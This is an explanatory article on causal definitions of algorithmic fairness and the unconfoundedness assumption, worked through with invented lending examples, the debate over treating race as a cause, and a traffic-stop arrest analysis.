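# Counterfactual and causal definitions of fairness, and the unconfoundedness assumption behind them

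## Potential outcomes, causal models and group fairness measures

Causal definitions of fairness judge a decision about a person by comparing it with what would have happened to the same person under another condition. In some definitions, the other condition is a different race or sex, used to judge whether the decision would have changed; in others, it is a different decision, used to judge what would have followed, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed many such definitions since about 2017. They build on a theory whose central idea Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1920s for agricultural experiments, and which Donald Rubin extended from the 1970s to data gathered outside experiments. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so checking one of these definitions against records requires an assumption. The main one, unconfoundedness,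 means roughly that among people whose records look alike, who falls under which condition is as good as random.

If a lender approves 60 per cent of applications from one group and 40 per cent from another, the gap alone doesn't establish that the lender treats the groups differently. The lender may apply one rule to everybody, and applicants in the second group may have lower incomes or shorter credit histories. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, make the same point about hiring. A racial gap in hiring rates can come from discrimination by the firm or from differences in qualifications, and those differences may themselves result from discrimination in schools. As they describe anti-discrimination law, an employer is not liable for selecting on qualifications that the job requires, without regard to race. To show that the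 lender caused the gap, one would ideally watch it decide on the same applicants twice, once as members of each group.

### Potential outcomes

The protected attribute, A, is a trait such as race or sex that should not lead a lender to treat people unfairly. A = 1 for the group with the higher approval rate and A = 0 for the other. The decision, D, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A potential outcome is the value a variable would take for a given person under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurred. Each applicant therefore has two potential decisions. D(0) is the decision the applicant would receive as a member of group 0, and D(1) is the decision the applicant would receive as a member of group 1. The variable whose value we imagine changing, here group membership, is called the treatment, a term from medical and farm trials.

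The individual effect of group membership is D(1) − D(0). It equals 1 for an applicant whom the lender would approve only as a member of group 1, and 0 for an applicant whose group makes no difference. The average effect is E[D(1) − D(0)], where E is the average over all applicants. The table gives both potential decisions for six invented applicants, as well as Y(1), which we need for the next question.

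| Applicant | A | D(0) | D(1) | Y(1) | What the lender's file holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refused |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approved, repaid |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approved, repaid |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approved, defaulted |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approved, repaid |

The lender approved all three applicants from group 1 and one of the three from group 0, a gap of two thirds. The average effect of group membership is one third, because it changes the decision for two of the six applicants, 1 and 6. The rest of the gap comes from the applicants' other characteristics. If everyone had belonged to group 0, the lender would still have approved two of the three applicants from group 1 and one of the three from group 0.

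An applicant belongs to one group and the lender decides once, so a real file records D(0) or D(1) but never both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because individual effects can't be determined without strong assumptions, most research estimates average effects. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Rahmattalabi and Xiang define "causal parity" as an average effect of zero, and a lender could meet that standard by favouring group 1 at one branch and group 0 at another.

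### Two causal questions about one loan

Y denotes the later outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults, and Y(d) denotes the outcome had the decision been d. The number in brackets refers to the group in D(1), the decision had the applicant belonged to group 1, but to the decision in Y(1), the repayment outcome had the lender approved. For a refused applicant, we can ask whether the lender would have approved the same person from the other group, and whether that person would have repaid if approved.

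The answers can be completely different. The lender would have approved applicant 1 as a member of group 1, which looks like discrimination, and someone who cares about equal handling will object to it even though applicant 1 would have defaulted. Applicant 2 would have repaid but would have been refused in either group, which someone who cares about creditworthy people getting credit will object to.

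Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sort causal definitions of fairness into two families, one based on counterfactuals that change the decision and the other on counterfactuals that change the protected attribute. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), however, uses "causal definitions" only for the second family and treats outcomes under different decisions separately.

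The two questions also differ in which data are missing. For the first, every applicant lacks one of the two potential decisions. For the second, Y(1) is missing only for applicants whom the lender refused, but those are the people the question is about. Y(0) plays no part here, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay. It can matter in other settings, such as the college admissions example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, where a rejected applicant may well graduate from another university. The treatment is group membership in the first question and the lender's decision in the second, so each question needs its own version of unconfoundedness.

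### Three group measures

Most work on fair prediction began with measures that involve no potential outcomes at all. They compare groups using only recorded quantities. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

The lender with approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent violates demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to this measure. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a predictor that identifies exactly who will repay.

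Their own proposal, equalized odds, brings in the outcome. Write Ŷ for the lender's prediction of Y. Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 this equates the true positive rates: of the people who repay, the lender must correctly predict the same share in each group. For y = 0 it equates the false positive rates, the shares of defaulters whom the lender wrongly expected to repay. Predictive parity turns the conditioning round and requires that a favourable prediction be equally reliable in each group:

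P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict whenever the base rate, the share of people with Y = 1, differs between groups and prediction is imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this conflict from an identity that relates the two error rates to the base rate and the reliability of positive predictions. The paper applied the result to data on Florida defendants, in which 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

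A lender that acts on its own predictions can check predictive parity from its loan records, because it learns Y for exactly the people with Ŷ = 1. It can't check equalized odds that way, because the true positive rate counts everyone who would repay, including people like applicant 2, whose repayment nobody will see. So a measure that looks purely statistical can depend on the missing values of Y(1) when the decision controls which outcomes occur.

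Group measures leave the causal question open even when Y is recorded for everyone. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, attribute and prediction, and they constructed two hypothetical worlds to test such measures. In the first, group membership is correlated with repayment, and the lender also sees a feature, such as financial activity, that is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines that feature with the applicant's group, which amounts to profiling. In the second, repayment depends on wealth alone, wealth is correlated with group, and the most accurate score is wealth. The distributions are chosen so that outcome, attribute and best score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any oblivious test therefore gives the same result for a score that uses the applicant's group and a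 score that ignores it. Access to the features themselves doesn't resolve the causal question without assumptions about what causes what.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a way of writing such assumptions down. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair if it would have the same distribution had the person's protected attribute been different, and uses the standard definition of a structural causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has observed variables, background factors that nothing in the model causes, and an equation for each observed variable that gives it as a function of its direct causes and background factors. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) explains that each equation describes how a value comes about, so one cannot rearrange it to make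 the effect determine the cause.

In this small model of the loan, which uses invented numbers, X is the applicant's credit score and U is everything else that affects the score.

X = 600 + 40A + U

D = 1 if X + 20A ≥ 650, and D = 0 otherwise

The graph of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect: from A to X, from U to X, from X to D, and from A straight to D. The last arrow stands for the lender's bonus of 20 points for members of group 1. The 40 points in the first equation come from outside the lender, perhaps from schools or employers. The model's builder also makes an assumption by leaving out an arrow from U to D, which is that the unrecorded factors affect the decision only through the credit score.

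Suppose a lender refuses an applicant from group 0 who has a score of 610. We can use Pearl's procedure to work out, in three steps, whether the lender would have approved this person if they had belonged to group 1.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened (abduction). Since 610 = 600 + 0 + U, this applicant's U is 10.
2. Change the variable (action). Set A = 1 and leave U at 10, because U describes the same person.
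3. Recompute everything downstream (prediction). The score becomes 600 + 40 + 10 = 650, the lender's total becomes 670, and D(1) = 1.

The lender would have approved the application. Switching only the group label in the file would still lead to a refusal, because the credit score stays at 610 and the lender's 20-point bonus raises it only to 630. In the causal model, the score changes along with its cause and becomes 650, which clears the threshold even without the bonus.

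Background factors are rarely so easy to recover. Suppose the loan officer's mood, U_D, also counts, so that approval requires X + 20A + U_D ≥ 650, and U_D is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50, whatever the applicant's group or score. The refusal at 610 then shows only that U_D was below 40. As a member of group 1, the applicant would have needed U_D to be at least −20. That condition holds for 60 points of the 90-point range still possible, so the probability of approval is two thirds. The first step uses the refusal as evidence about the officer's mood; without it, the probability would be 70 per cent.

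### How the two approaches relate

Potential outcomes and structural models describe the same counterfactuals, but the first approach takes D(0) and D(1) as given and adds assumptions about them as needed, while the second derives them from equations. Ibeling and Icard (2023) worked out the exact relation in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*. A structural model whose equations always have a unique solution defines a potential outcome for every variable under every possible intervention. A potential-outcome model may define only a few, and it need not obey all the rules that structural equations impose. One of these rules is composition. In the loan case, it means that if an applicant's score would be 650 in group 1, also setting the score to 650 does not change the decision they would receive in group 1. Given composition, a companion rule for variables that influence each other, and a complete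 set of potential outcomes, the two frameworks allow exactly the same counterfactual distributions.

That result concerns what the frameworks can express. It does not establish that a particular graph and a particular set of potential outcomes agree about a particular population. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) criticizes influential work on their "equivalence" for mostly translating graphs into independence conditions without proving that the counterfactuals themselves were equal.

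The practical difference is how much one has to assume. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, considers the approaches complementary but notes that researchers who use potential outcomes are wary of questions about what would have happened to a particular person. The six applicants illustrate why. Suppose an experimenter could randomly assign group membership to many applicants just like them. She would learn that the lender approves one half of them as members of group 0 and five sixths as members of group 1. She would still not know what share the lender would approve only as members of group 1. That share could be anywhere from one third to one half, because the lender might approve some applicants only as members of group 0.

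The loan model has no such gap, since its first equation gives every person exactly 40 extra points for belonging to group 1. Pearl states explicitly that linear equations assume equal effects in this way, and that the assumption may fail badly in a mixed population. Two models can have the same graph and predict the same result for every experiment, yet give different results for an individual applicant. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a possible strength of potential-outcome models and causal graphs, which is that researchers who want only general effects can use them without such extra assumptions.

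The 40 points must also be estimated, probably by comparing average credit scores in the two groups. The difference between those averages is the effect of A only if U has the same average in both groups. The graph represents this assumption by having no arrow between A and U and no common cause of the two. In the language of potential outcomes, the assumption is a form of unconfoundedness.

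## What unconfoundedness requires

Stated exactly, unconfoundedness is the condition that, given the recorded covariates, X, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Some authors call it ignorability, others exchangeability. With ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", the two versions are:

Attribute unconfoundedness: D(a) ⊥ A | X, for a = 0 and a = 1

Decision unconfoundedness: Y(d) ⊥ D | X, for d = 0 and d = 1

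Among applicants whose files look the same, some belong to group 0 and some to group 1. The first assumption, attribute unconfoundedness, holds if the lender would have approved the same share of both sets had everyone belonged to group 0, and also had everyone belonged to group 1. The files therefore have to contain anything that sways the lender and is more common in one group than in the other among people who otherwise look alike. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could go wrong in a study of whether prosecutors charge arrested people differently by race. Prosecutors might read witness statements that the researcher never receives, and white people's cases might have such statements more often. The missing statements would not violate the assumption if they were equally common in comparable cases, or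 if prosecutors ignored them.

Decision unconfoundedness holds for Y(1) if approved and refused applicants with the same file would have repaid at the same rate had the lender approved everybody. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, note that the assumption holds if X contains all the information used for the decision. This is more than the assumption needs, since a loan officer's bad mood can go unrecorded if it is unrelated to who would repay. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, require only the variables that influence both the decision and the potential outcome. They study calls to a child welfare hotline, where staff decide whether to investigate a family, and they think the assumption may be reasonable because the records capture most of the information staff use.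 The records still omit anything a call worker hears in the caller's voice and doesn't write down.

The same file can satisfy one version of unconfoundedness but not the other. Suppose the officer forms an unrecorded impression of each applicant's character, the impression predicts repayment well, and both groups make equally good impressions. Attribute unconfoundedness holds, but decision unconfoundedness fails because the approved applicants are more reliable than their files show. Suppose instead that the officer favours members of his golf club, most of whom belong to one group, and that membership has no bearing on repayment. Then decision unconfoundedness can hold while attribute unconfoundedness fails.

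### From potential decisions to approval rates

The assumption is used for identification, which means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the distribution of observed data. Here the quantity is E[D(a)], the share of all applicants whom the lender would approve if everyone belonged to group a. The derivation also requires consistency and overlap. Consistency means that the observed decision equals the potential decision for the applicant's own group, so D = D(a) whenever A = a. Overlap means that every type of applicant in the data has some chance of belonging to each group, so P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs.

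E[D(a)] = Σₓ E[D(a) | X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[D(a) | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[D | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

The first line holds because an overall average is the average of the averages within each type x, weighted by how common the type is. The second line uses unconfoundedness. Among applicants of type x, D(a) has the same average in both groups, so we can average over group a alone. Overlap guarantees that group a includes applicants of type x. The third line uses consistency to replace the potential decision with the recorded one. The result depends only on group a's approval rate within each type and the share of applicants of each type, both of which can be calculated from the lender's records. Gaebler and colleagues prove their result on charging decisions by the same steps, applied to arrested people.

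The last line is the adjustment formula. Its weights, P(X = x), come from all applicants together. With group a's own mix of types as weights, the formula would simply return group a's raw approval rate. For the second treatment the formula has the same shape:

E[Y(d)] = Σₓ E[Y | D = d, X = x] · P(X = x)

With d = 1, this gives the share of all applicants who would repay if the lender approved everyone, worked out from the borrowers it did approve.

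### A loan officer and documented collateral

An officer approves 80 per cent of applicants who can document collateral (property that the bank may seize if they default) and 40 per cent of those who can't, whatever their group. In group 0, 60 per cent have documented collateral, against 30 per cent in group 1, so this time group 0 has the higher raw approval rate. With 100 applicants in each group, the records look like this:

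| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with collateral | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among them | 48 | 24 |
| Applicants without collateral | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among them | 16 | 28 |
| Approved in all | 64 | 52 |

The raw gap is 12 percentage points. To apply the formula, let X be documented collateral, which 90 of the 200 applicants (45 per cent) have.

E[D(0)] = 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.58

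E[D(1)] = 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.58

The gap disappears. If attribute unconfoundedness holds given collateral, the officer would approve 58 per cent of these people whichever group they all belonged to, and the original 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in collateral. This result clears only the officer, not whatever left group 1 with less property. It also depends on the bank having recorded collateral. Without that column, an auditor would be left with the 12-point gap.

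### What the assumption is easily confused with

Attribute unconfoundedness is an assumption about the potential decisions D(0) and D(1), not the observed decision D. It differs from demographic parity, D ⊥ A, which says that the observed decision is independent of the protected attribute. It also differs from D ⊥ A | X, which says that the two are independent given the covariates, so there is no disparity among people with the same file. An auditor who assumed either of these conditions would be assuming what the audit is meant to test.

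If the officer is instead biased, and approves members of group 1 at 70 per cent with collateral and 30 per cent without, the observed decision depends on group even among people with the same collateral. Unconfoundedness can still hold, because it requires only that applicants with the same collateral would be approved at the same rate in both groups if the officer took them all for members of the same group. The formula then gives 58 per cent for group 0 and 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 48 per cent for group 1, which recovers the officer's 10-point penalty. Equal approval rates don't establish unconfoundedness, because an officer who marks down group 1 may still approve both groups equally often if group 1's applicants have better references that nobody recorded.

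Rahmattalabi and Xiang list the assumption as conditional exchangeability. Their formula is easy to misread because it uses the letter for the observed decision where the potential decisions belong, and only the next line defines that letter as the pair of potential decisions. In the notation used here, the correct statement is {D(0), D(1)} ⊥ A | X.

Consistency can fail when a treatment comes in several versions. An officer may infer an applicant's group from a name, an accent or an address, and react differently to each, in which case "the decision had the applicant belonged to group 1" has no single value. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that an experiment that changes the names on résumés measures only discrimination based on names, and that changing postcodes would have given a different result. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, regard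 the single-version requirement as trivially satisfied when the treatment is a protected attribute, which seems too hasty given these differences.

No interference between people is another separate condition, and it is built into the notation used so far. Writing D(1) for one applicant assumes that the decision doesn't depend on the other applicants' groups. Rahmattalabi and Xiang give the example of a recruiter who judges a fourth résumé more harshly after reading three exceptional ones. A bank with money for only fifty loans has the same problem, since each approval leaves one fewer loan for the other applicants.

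Overlap fails if some type of person appears in only one group. In the prosecution study, it would fail if the police had arrested only black people for a particular alleged offence, because there would be no white person's case to compare with theirs. Gaebler and colleagues would then drop that offence and estimate the effect for the rest, so the result would cover fewer people. In studies of loan decisions, such exclusions can be a serious limitation. A bank that refuses everyone with a credit score below 580 has no repayment records for them, and a study that leaves them out omits many of the people whom the bank may be treating unfairly.

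If a bank's decision D follows a fixed rule based only on X, everyone with the same file gets the same decision. Decision unconfoundedness then holds automatically, but overlap fails for every type of applicant, because the bank approves either all applicants of that type or none. To learn what refused applicants would have done, an analyst needs some variation in the decisions that is unrelated to repayment, such as variation caused by a loan officer's mood.

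Authors disagree about whether unconfoundedness includes overlap. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (Liu and Xie, 2025) includes overlap in its unconfoundedness assumption, while *A Classification of Assignment Mechanisms* (Imbens and Rubin) lists a non-zero chance of each treatment as a separate restriction. Separating the two is more useful in an audit, because an auditor can check overlap by looking in the data for types of people who appear in only one group, but has no such check for unconfoundedness.

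### Why records cannot test it, and why randomisation secures it

For applicants of type x, attribute unconfoundedness implies

E[D(1) | A = 1, X = x] = E[D(1) | A = 0, X = x]

By consistency, the left side is the approval rate of group 1, which we can compute from the records. The right side is the rate at which the lender would have approved members of group 0 had they belonged to group 1, which no record contains. In the collateral example, the officer approved 48 of the 60 applicants from group 0 who had collateral. Had they belonged to group 1, she might have approved 48 of them, or 30, or none, and the table would be the same. So, as Khademi and colleagues put it, observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict the assumption.

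A bigger dataset doesn't help when a confounder is unmeasured. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) considers a researcher who follows good practice in every other respect but never records one confounder. The researcher keeps adding other features and estimating more precisely, but neither reveals the problem. The paper contrasts this with the t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, which usually works well on moderately skewed data even though it formally assumes a normal distribution. The bias from a hidden confounder may be small, perhaps one percentage point, but it doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so with enough applicants even one point will look statistically significant.

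Randomisation solves the problem by controlling how the treatment is assigned. Suppose a bank removes the names from its applications and tosses a coin to decide which of two names, one typical of each group, to print on each file. The toss has no connection with what the officer would do with the file under either name. The potential decisions are therefore independent of the treatment without conditioning on any covariates, and every file has a chance of getting either name. If the bank used coins with different odds at different branches, both would still hold given the branch.

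The assumption came out of thinking about experiments. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, treated unobserved potential outcomes as missing values to predict, and asked when an analyst may disregard how people came to receive their treatments. He called an assignment mechanism "ignorable" if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Otherwise the analyst has to model the mechanism too, and the conclusions become sensitive to the analyst's prior assumptions. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, then defined "strongly ignorable" assignment by two requirements. The two potential outcomes must be jointly independent of the treatment given the covariates, and everyone's probability of treatment must lie strictly between zero and one. They remark that a randomised trial is known to meet the first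 requirement, while a non-randomised one usually isn't known to.

Their condition implies Rubin's, but not the reverse. For example, a bank might make trial loans one at a time and choose each new borrower based on how earlier ones repaid. Its choices depend on borrowers' outcomes, but it uses only recorded values, so its mechanism can still be ignorable in the 1978 sense.

An analyst who has both a randomised trial and ordinary records can test unconfoundedness by comparing them. Liu and Xie estimate the same average effect from each source, resample both datasets many times, and reject unconfoundedness if zero lies outside the range that covers most of the differences between the two estimates. To test decision unconfoundedness this way, a bank would have to approve some applicants at random. A rejection is evidence of confounding, provided that the effect is the same in both populations.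 A pass is much weaker evidence of unconfoundedness, because a small trial can miss a moderate bias and opposite biases for different types of applicant can cancel out in the average.

### Why more covariates are not always better

It is often right to adjust for every recorded variable, since a missing covariate can invalidate the comparison. Adding collateral, for example, removed a misleading gap. Imai and Jiang also advise including the protected attribute in X when studying the effect of a decision, if it is unclear whether the decision-maker used it.

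Adjusting for a post-treatment variable, one that is fixed after the treatment and possibly affected by it, can bias the estimate. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a firm whose interviewers give one sex unfairly low scores, which the firm then uses to decide whom to hire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interviewers pass 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of equally good women, and the firm hires everyone who passes and nobody else. Being a woman then lowers an applicant's chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. But men and women with the same interview result are hired at the same rate, so adjusting for that result gives a gap of zero.

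The error can even reverse the sign of the estimate. If interviewers mark women down, women with a given score are on average better than men with that score. If the manager who makes the final choice notices this difference, she will hire women more often than men at every score, and the figures adjusted for score will look like discrimination against men.

Whether a covariate comes after the treatment depends on whose decisions are being studied. In the prosecution example, the police report comes after the arresting officer perceives the suspect's race, and the officer's prejudice may have influenced it. But the report comes before the prosecutor perceives the suspect's race, so Gaebler and colleagues adjust for it when they study the prosecutor, even if the arrest itself was discriminatory. Adjusting for the report would be a mistake in a study of the combined effect of arrest and charging.

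Covariates fixed before the treatment have a drawback as well, because each one divides the applicants into smaller types. With enough detail, every applicant is unique, and nobody in the other group has the same file. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if assignment is strongly ignorable given X, it is also strongly ignorable given the propensity score, the probability of treatment given X. An analyst can therefore ease the problem by comparing people who have the same propensity score, even if their files differ. The score usually has to be estimated from a model, and it doesn't correct for anything missing from X. It also can't create overlap where there is none. If adding a covariate such as the applicant's street leaves some streets with members of only one group, the analyst can no longer compare the two groups on those streets.

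### Averages without the joint distribution

The adjustment formula gives E[D(0)] and E[D(1)] separately, but not the joint distribution of D(0) and D(1), which is the share of people with each combination of values. The earlier example of the six applicants had the same problem, and unconfoundedness doesn't solve it.

In the collateral example, the officer would approve 80 per cent of applicants with collateral if they were all in group 0, and 80 per cent if they were all in group 1. She might approve the same people in both cases, or she might approve 20 per cent only as members of group 0 and a different 20 per cent only as members of group 1. Among applicants without collateral, she would approve 40 per cent in each case, and the two sets might not overlap. The share of all 200 applicants whose decision depends on their group could therefore be anything from zero to 62 per cent, and the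 adjusted gap would be zero in every case. This matters a good deal for counterfactual fairness, which concerns individuals.

Narrowing the range requires a further assumption. Imai and Jiang use monotonicity, which means that the treatment can change outcomes in only one direction. In their example, a judge detains (D = 1) or releases (D = 0) an arrested person, and Y = 1 stands for a new crime. They assume that no one would commit a new crime if detained but not if released. Suppose the adjusted crime rate is 50 per cent under release and 30 per cent under detention. Under unconfoundedness alone, the share of people who would offend only if released could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, but with monotonicity it is exactly 20 per cent.

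In the loan officer example, the corresponding assumption is that belonging to group 1 never helps an applicant. An adjusted gap of zero would then mean that group membership made no difference for any of the 200 applicants. The assumption is false if she favours some members of group 1 and penalises others.

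## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a causal question

Every calculation so far has treated D(1) as a real quantity, even for applicants from group 0. This is harmless when the treatment is a medicine, because a doctor could have given the patient the other pill. It is much less obvious what would have had to happen for an applicant to be of another race or sex on the day of the application. If nothing could have made that happen, attribute unconfoundedness is an assumption about values that don't exist.

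### The argument that race cannot be a treatment

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, discusses an argument that the statistician Paul Holland made in 1986:

1. A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to one unit under two conditions, so the unit must be able to undergo either of them.
2. A person can't undergo a different race. Race is an attribute, and a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit.
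3. Nobody therefore has a potential outcome under another race, and "the effect of race" on a person is undefined.

Holland argues that people who speak of the effects of race are really describing associations between race and outcomes. The argument's slogan is "No causation without manipulation".

Timing is a related difficulty, because a treatment happens at a particular moment and does not change earlier events. Kohler-Hausmann imagines asking how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton, not Donald Trump, had taken office in January 2017. Clinton could have taken office only if the election had gone differently, so we would have to imagine a different past as well. Imagining the comedian Eddie Murphy as white from the age of 23 has the same problem, because his education, speech and humour came from a life lived as a black man. Imagining the change at his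 conception leaves earlier events intact, but then almost everything an employer could record about him is a post-treatment variable, and adjusting for it risks the kind of bias that interview scores caused in the hiring example.

Several authors reply that the argument confuses what researchers can do with what they can meaningfully ask. The economist James Heckman objected that one can define an effect without being able to estimate it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, borrow the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's example of smoking. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they still estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended race and sex as causes in a 2014 commentary, which Kusner and colleagues cite when they call it "counterproductive" to deny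 that race and sex are causes. For Kusner and colleagues, setting the attribute A to another value is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be feasible alone even if all of them together are not. They think claims of unfairness are credible because we can trace plausible causal chains from the attribute to the outcome.

These replies address practical impossibility but not the second premise. We know roughly what a smoker would be like without cigarettes, but an analyst who refers to changing a person's race has to specify what else about the person changes. Two analysts who specify different changes will estimate different effects.

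### Replacing race with its perception

In 2011, James Greiner and Rubin proposed avoiding this problem by making the decision-maker, rather than the applicant, the unit whose potential outcomes are studied. The treatment becomes the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it. D(1) is then the decision the loan officer would make if she perceived the applicant as a member of group 1, which doesn't require the applicant to become a different person.

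Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. The make-up changes how other people perceive him but not his past. Experimenters do something similar when they change the names on résumés, and Gaebler and colleagues imagine replacing the word "white" with "Black" in the police report that a prosecutor reads.

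Kohler-Hausmann lists the assumptions that this proposal itself needs. Each officer must have a single, distinct idea of each group, all officers must have the same idea, and it must not matter how an officer comes to perceive the applicant's race. These are versions of consistency. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow pointed out in 2016 that an experimenter controls only the signal of race. For example, a recruiter who never reads the name at the top of a résumé has received the signal but not perceived it.

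The proposal also narrows what counts as discrimination. Greiner and Rubin acknowledged that much depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events. Excusing a loan officer for those events seems right in a lawsuit, but someone who wants to know how race affects access to credit would also ask about schools and employers.

### Choosing the moment

People perceive a person's race or sex at a particular time, so an analyst has to specify when the imagined change in perception happens. This determines which variables are pre-treatment, meaning fixed before the change, and which are post-treatment.

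Rahmattalabi and Xiang show the consequences in a simulation of 100,000 job applicants who are interviewed and then either hired or rejected. Both stages favour men. When they increased the bias in the interview but not in the final decision, the effect of gender grew if measured from before the interview but hardly changed if measured from after it. The later measurement takes the interview score as given, so it leaves out the added bias.

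Courts face the same choice, usually without describing it that way. In a case that the US Department of Justice brought against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, the department's expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on warnings, citations and arrests. In 2015 the judge found the analysis unsatisfactory, partly because it didn't adjust for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann replies that deputies learn about a driver's behaviour after they have seen the driver, and that their own prejudice may affect both the behaviour and the written record of it. If the effect is measured from the moment the deputy first sees the driver, adjusting for behaviour can hide discrimination. The judge's demand makes sense only if the effect is measured from a later point, which leaves out anything the deputy had already done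 to provoke the driver.

One decision-maker can form a perception of a person's race at two different moments. Gaebler and colleagues describe an officer who glimpses a passing driver's skin, pulls the car over, and then reads a name on the licence that is typical of another group. An analyst could imagine changing either perception.

A late starting point also limits the study to people who got that far. When Gaebler and colleagues study charging, they have data only on people whom the police arrested, so the assumption they need is "subset ignorability". With M = 1 for an arrest and A for race as the prosecutor perceives it, this is

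D(a) ⊥ A | X, M = 1, for a = 0 and a = 1

Discriminatory arrests don't by themselves violate unconfoundedness. Suppose the police arrest black suspects on weaker evidence than white suspects, so that the cases against arrested black suspects are weaker on average. If X records the strength of the evidence, the analyst can still compare black and white suspects whose cases are equally strong. If it doesn't, prosecutors who charge black suspects more harshly may look even-handed, because the weaker evidence reduces the charges against black suspects.

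Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a trade-off in choosing when the imagined change happens. A later moment makes more of the recorded variables pre-treatment, which can make attribute unconfoundedness more plausible, but the analyst can no longer detect earlier discrimination. A later moment doesn't always make the assumption more plausible. Suppose some drivers get angry during a search, nobody records it, and angry drivers are more likely to be arrested. If the imagined change comes before the search, the anger is one of its possible consequences, and the analyst doesn't need a record of it. If the change comes after the search, the anger is already present, and it becomes a hidden confounder if it is more common in one group.

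### Causal parity in New Orleans traffic stops

Rahmattalabi and Xiang build the timing into causal parity, their requirement that E[D(1) − D(0)] = 0. The effect in question is that of a specific change in how the decision-maker perceives the protected attribute, made at a specific time. A stricter version, conditional causal parity, requires the average effect to be zero for every type of person:

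E[D(1) − D(0) | X = x] = 0, for every x

The lender whose branches favour opposite groups fails the stricter version if X includes the branch, but opposite effects can still cancel out among people with identical files.

They applied causal parity to vehicle stops in New Orleans from 2017 onwards, keeping only drivers the police had recorded as Black or white. Let A = 1 for drivers the officer perceives as white, A = 0 for those perceived as Black, and D = 1 for an arrest. To estimate what would happen if the perception changed just before the search decision, they trained three small neural networks in sequence. These predicted whether the officer would search the driver, what the search would find, and whether the officer would make an arrest, with each prediction feeding into the next. If the first network predicted no search, they set the search result to nothing found. For the later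 starting point, the arrest decision, they kept the actual search and its result and changed only the perception.

| When the perception changes | What the estimate takes as given | White-minus-Black difference in arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | District, hour, month, officer assignment and other facts about the stop | −8.2 points |
| Before the arrest | The same, plus whether the officer searched and what the search found | −3.9 points |
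| No adjustment (raw gap) | Nothing | −8.3 points |

A negative figure means that officers arrest drivers less often when they perceive them as white. Changing the perception before the search also lowered the search rate by 5.5 points and the rate of finding contraband by 1.5 points. Roughly half of the 8.2 points therefore seems to come through the search. A lawyer challenging how officers handled the whole encounter after the stop would use the larger figure, and one challenging only the arrest decision would use the smaller one. Neither figure includes discrimination in deciding whom to pull over.

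The estimate of −8.2 is almost the same as the raw gap, so the recorded covariates explain very little of it. Discrimination may account for nearly all of the gap, or the records may lack relevant facts. For example, an outstanding warrant could lead to an arrest whatever the driver's race. If warrants are more common among Black drivers and the data omit them, both estimates are too large.

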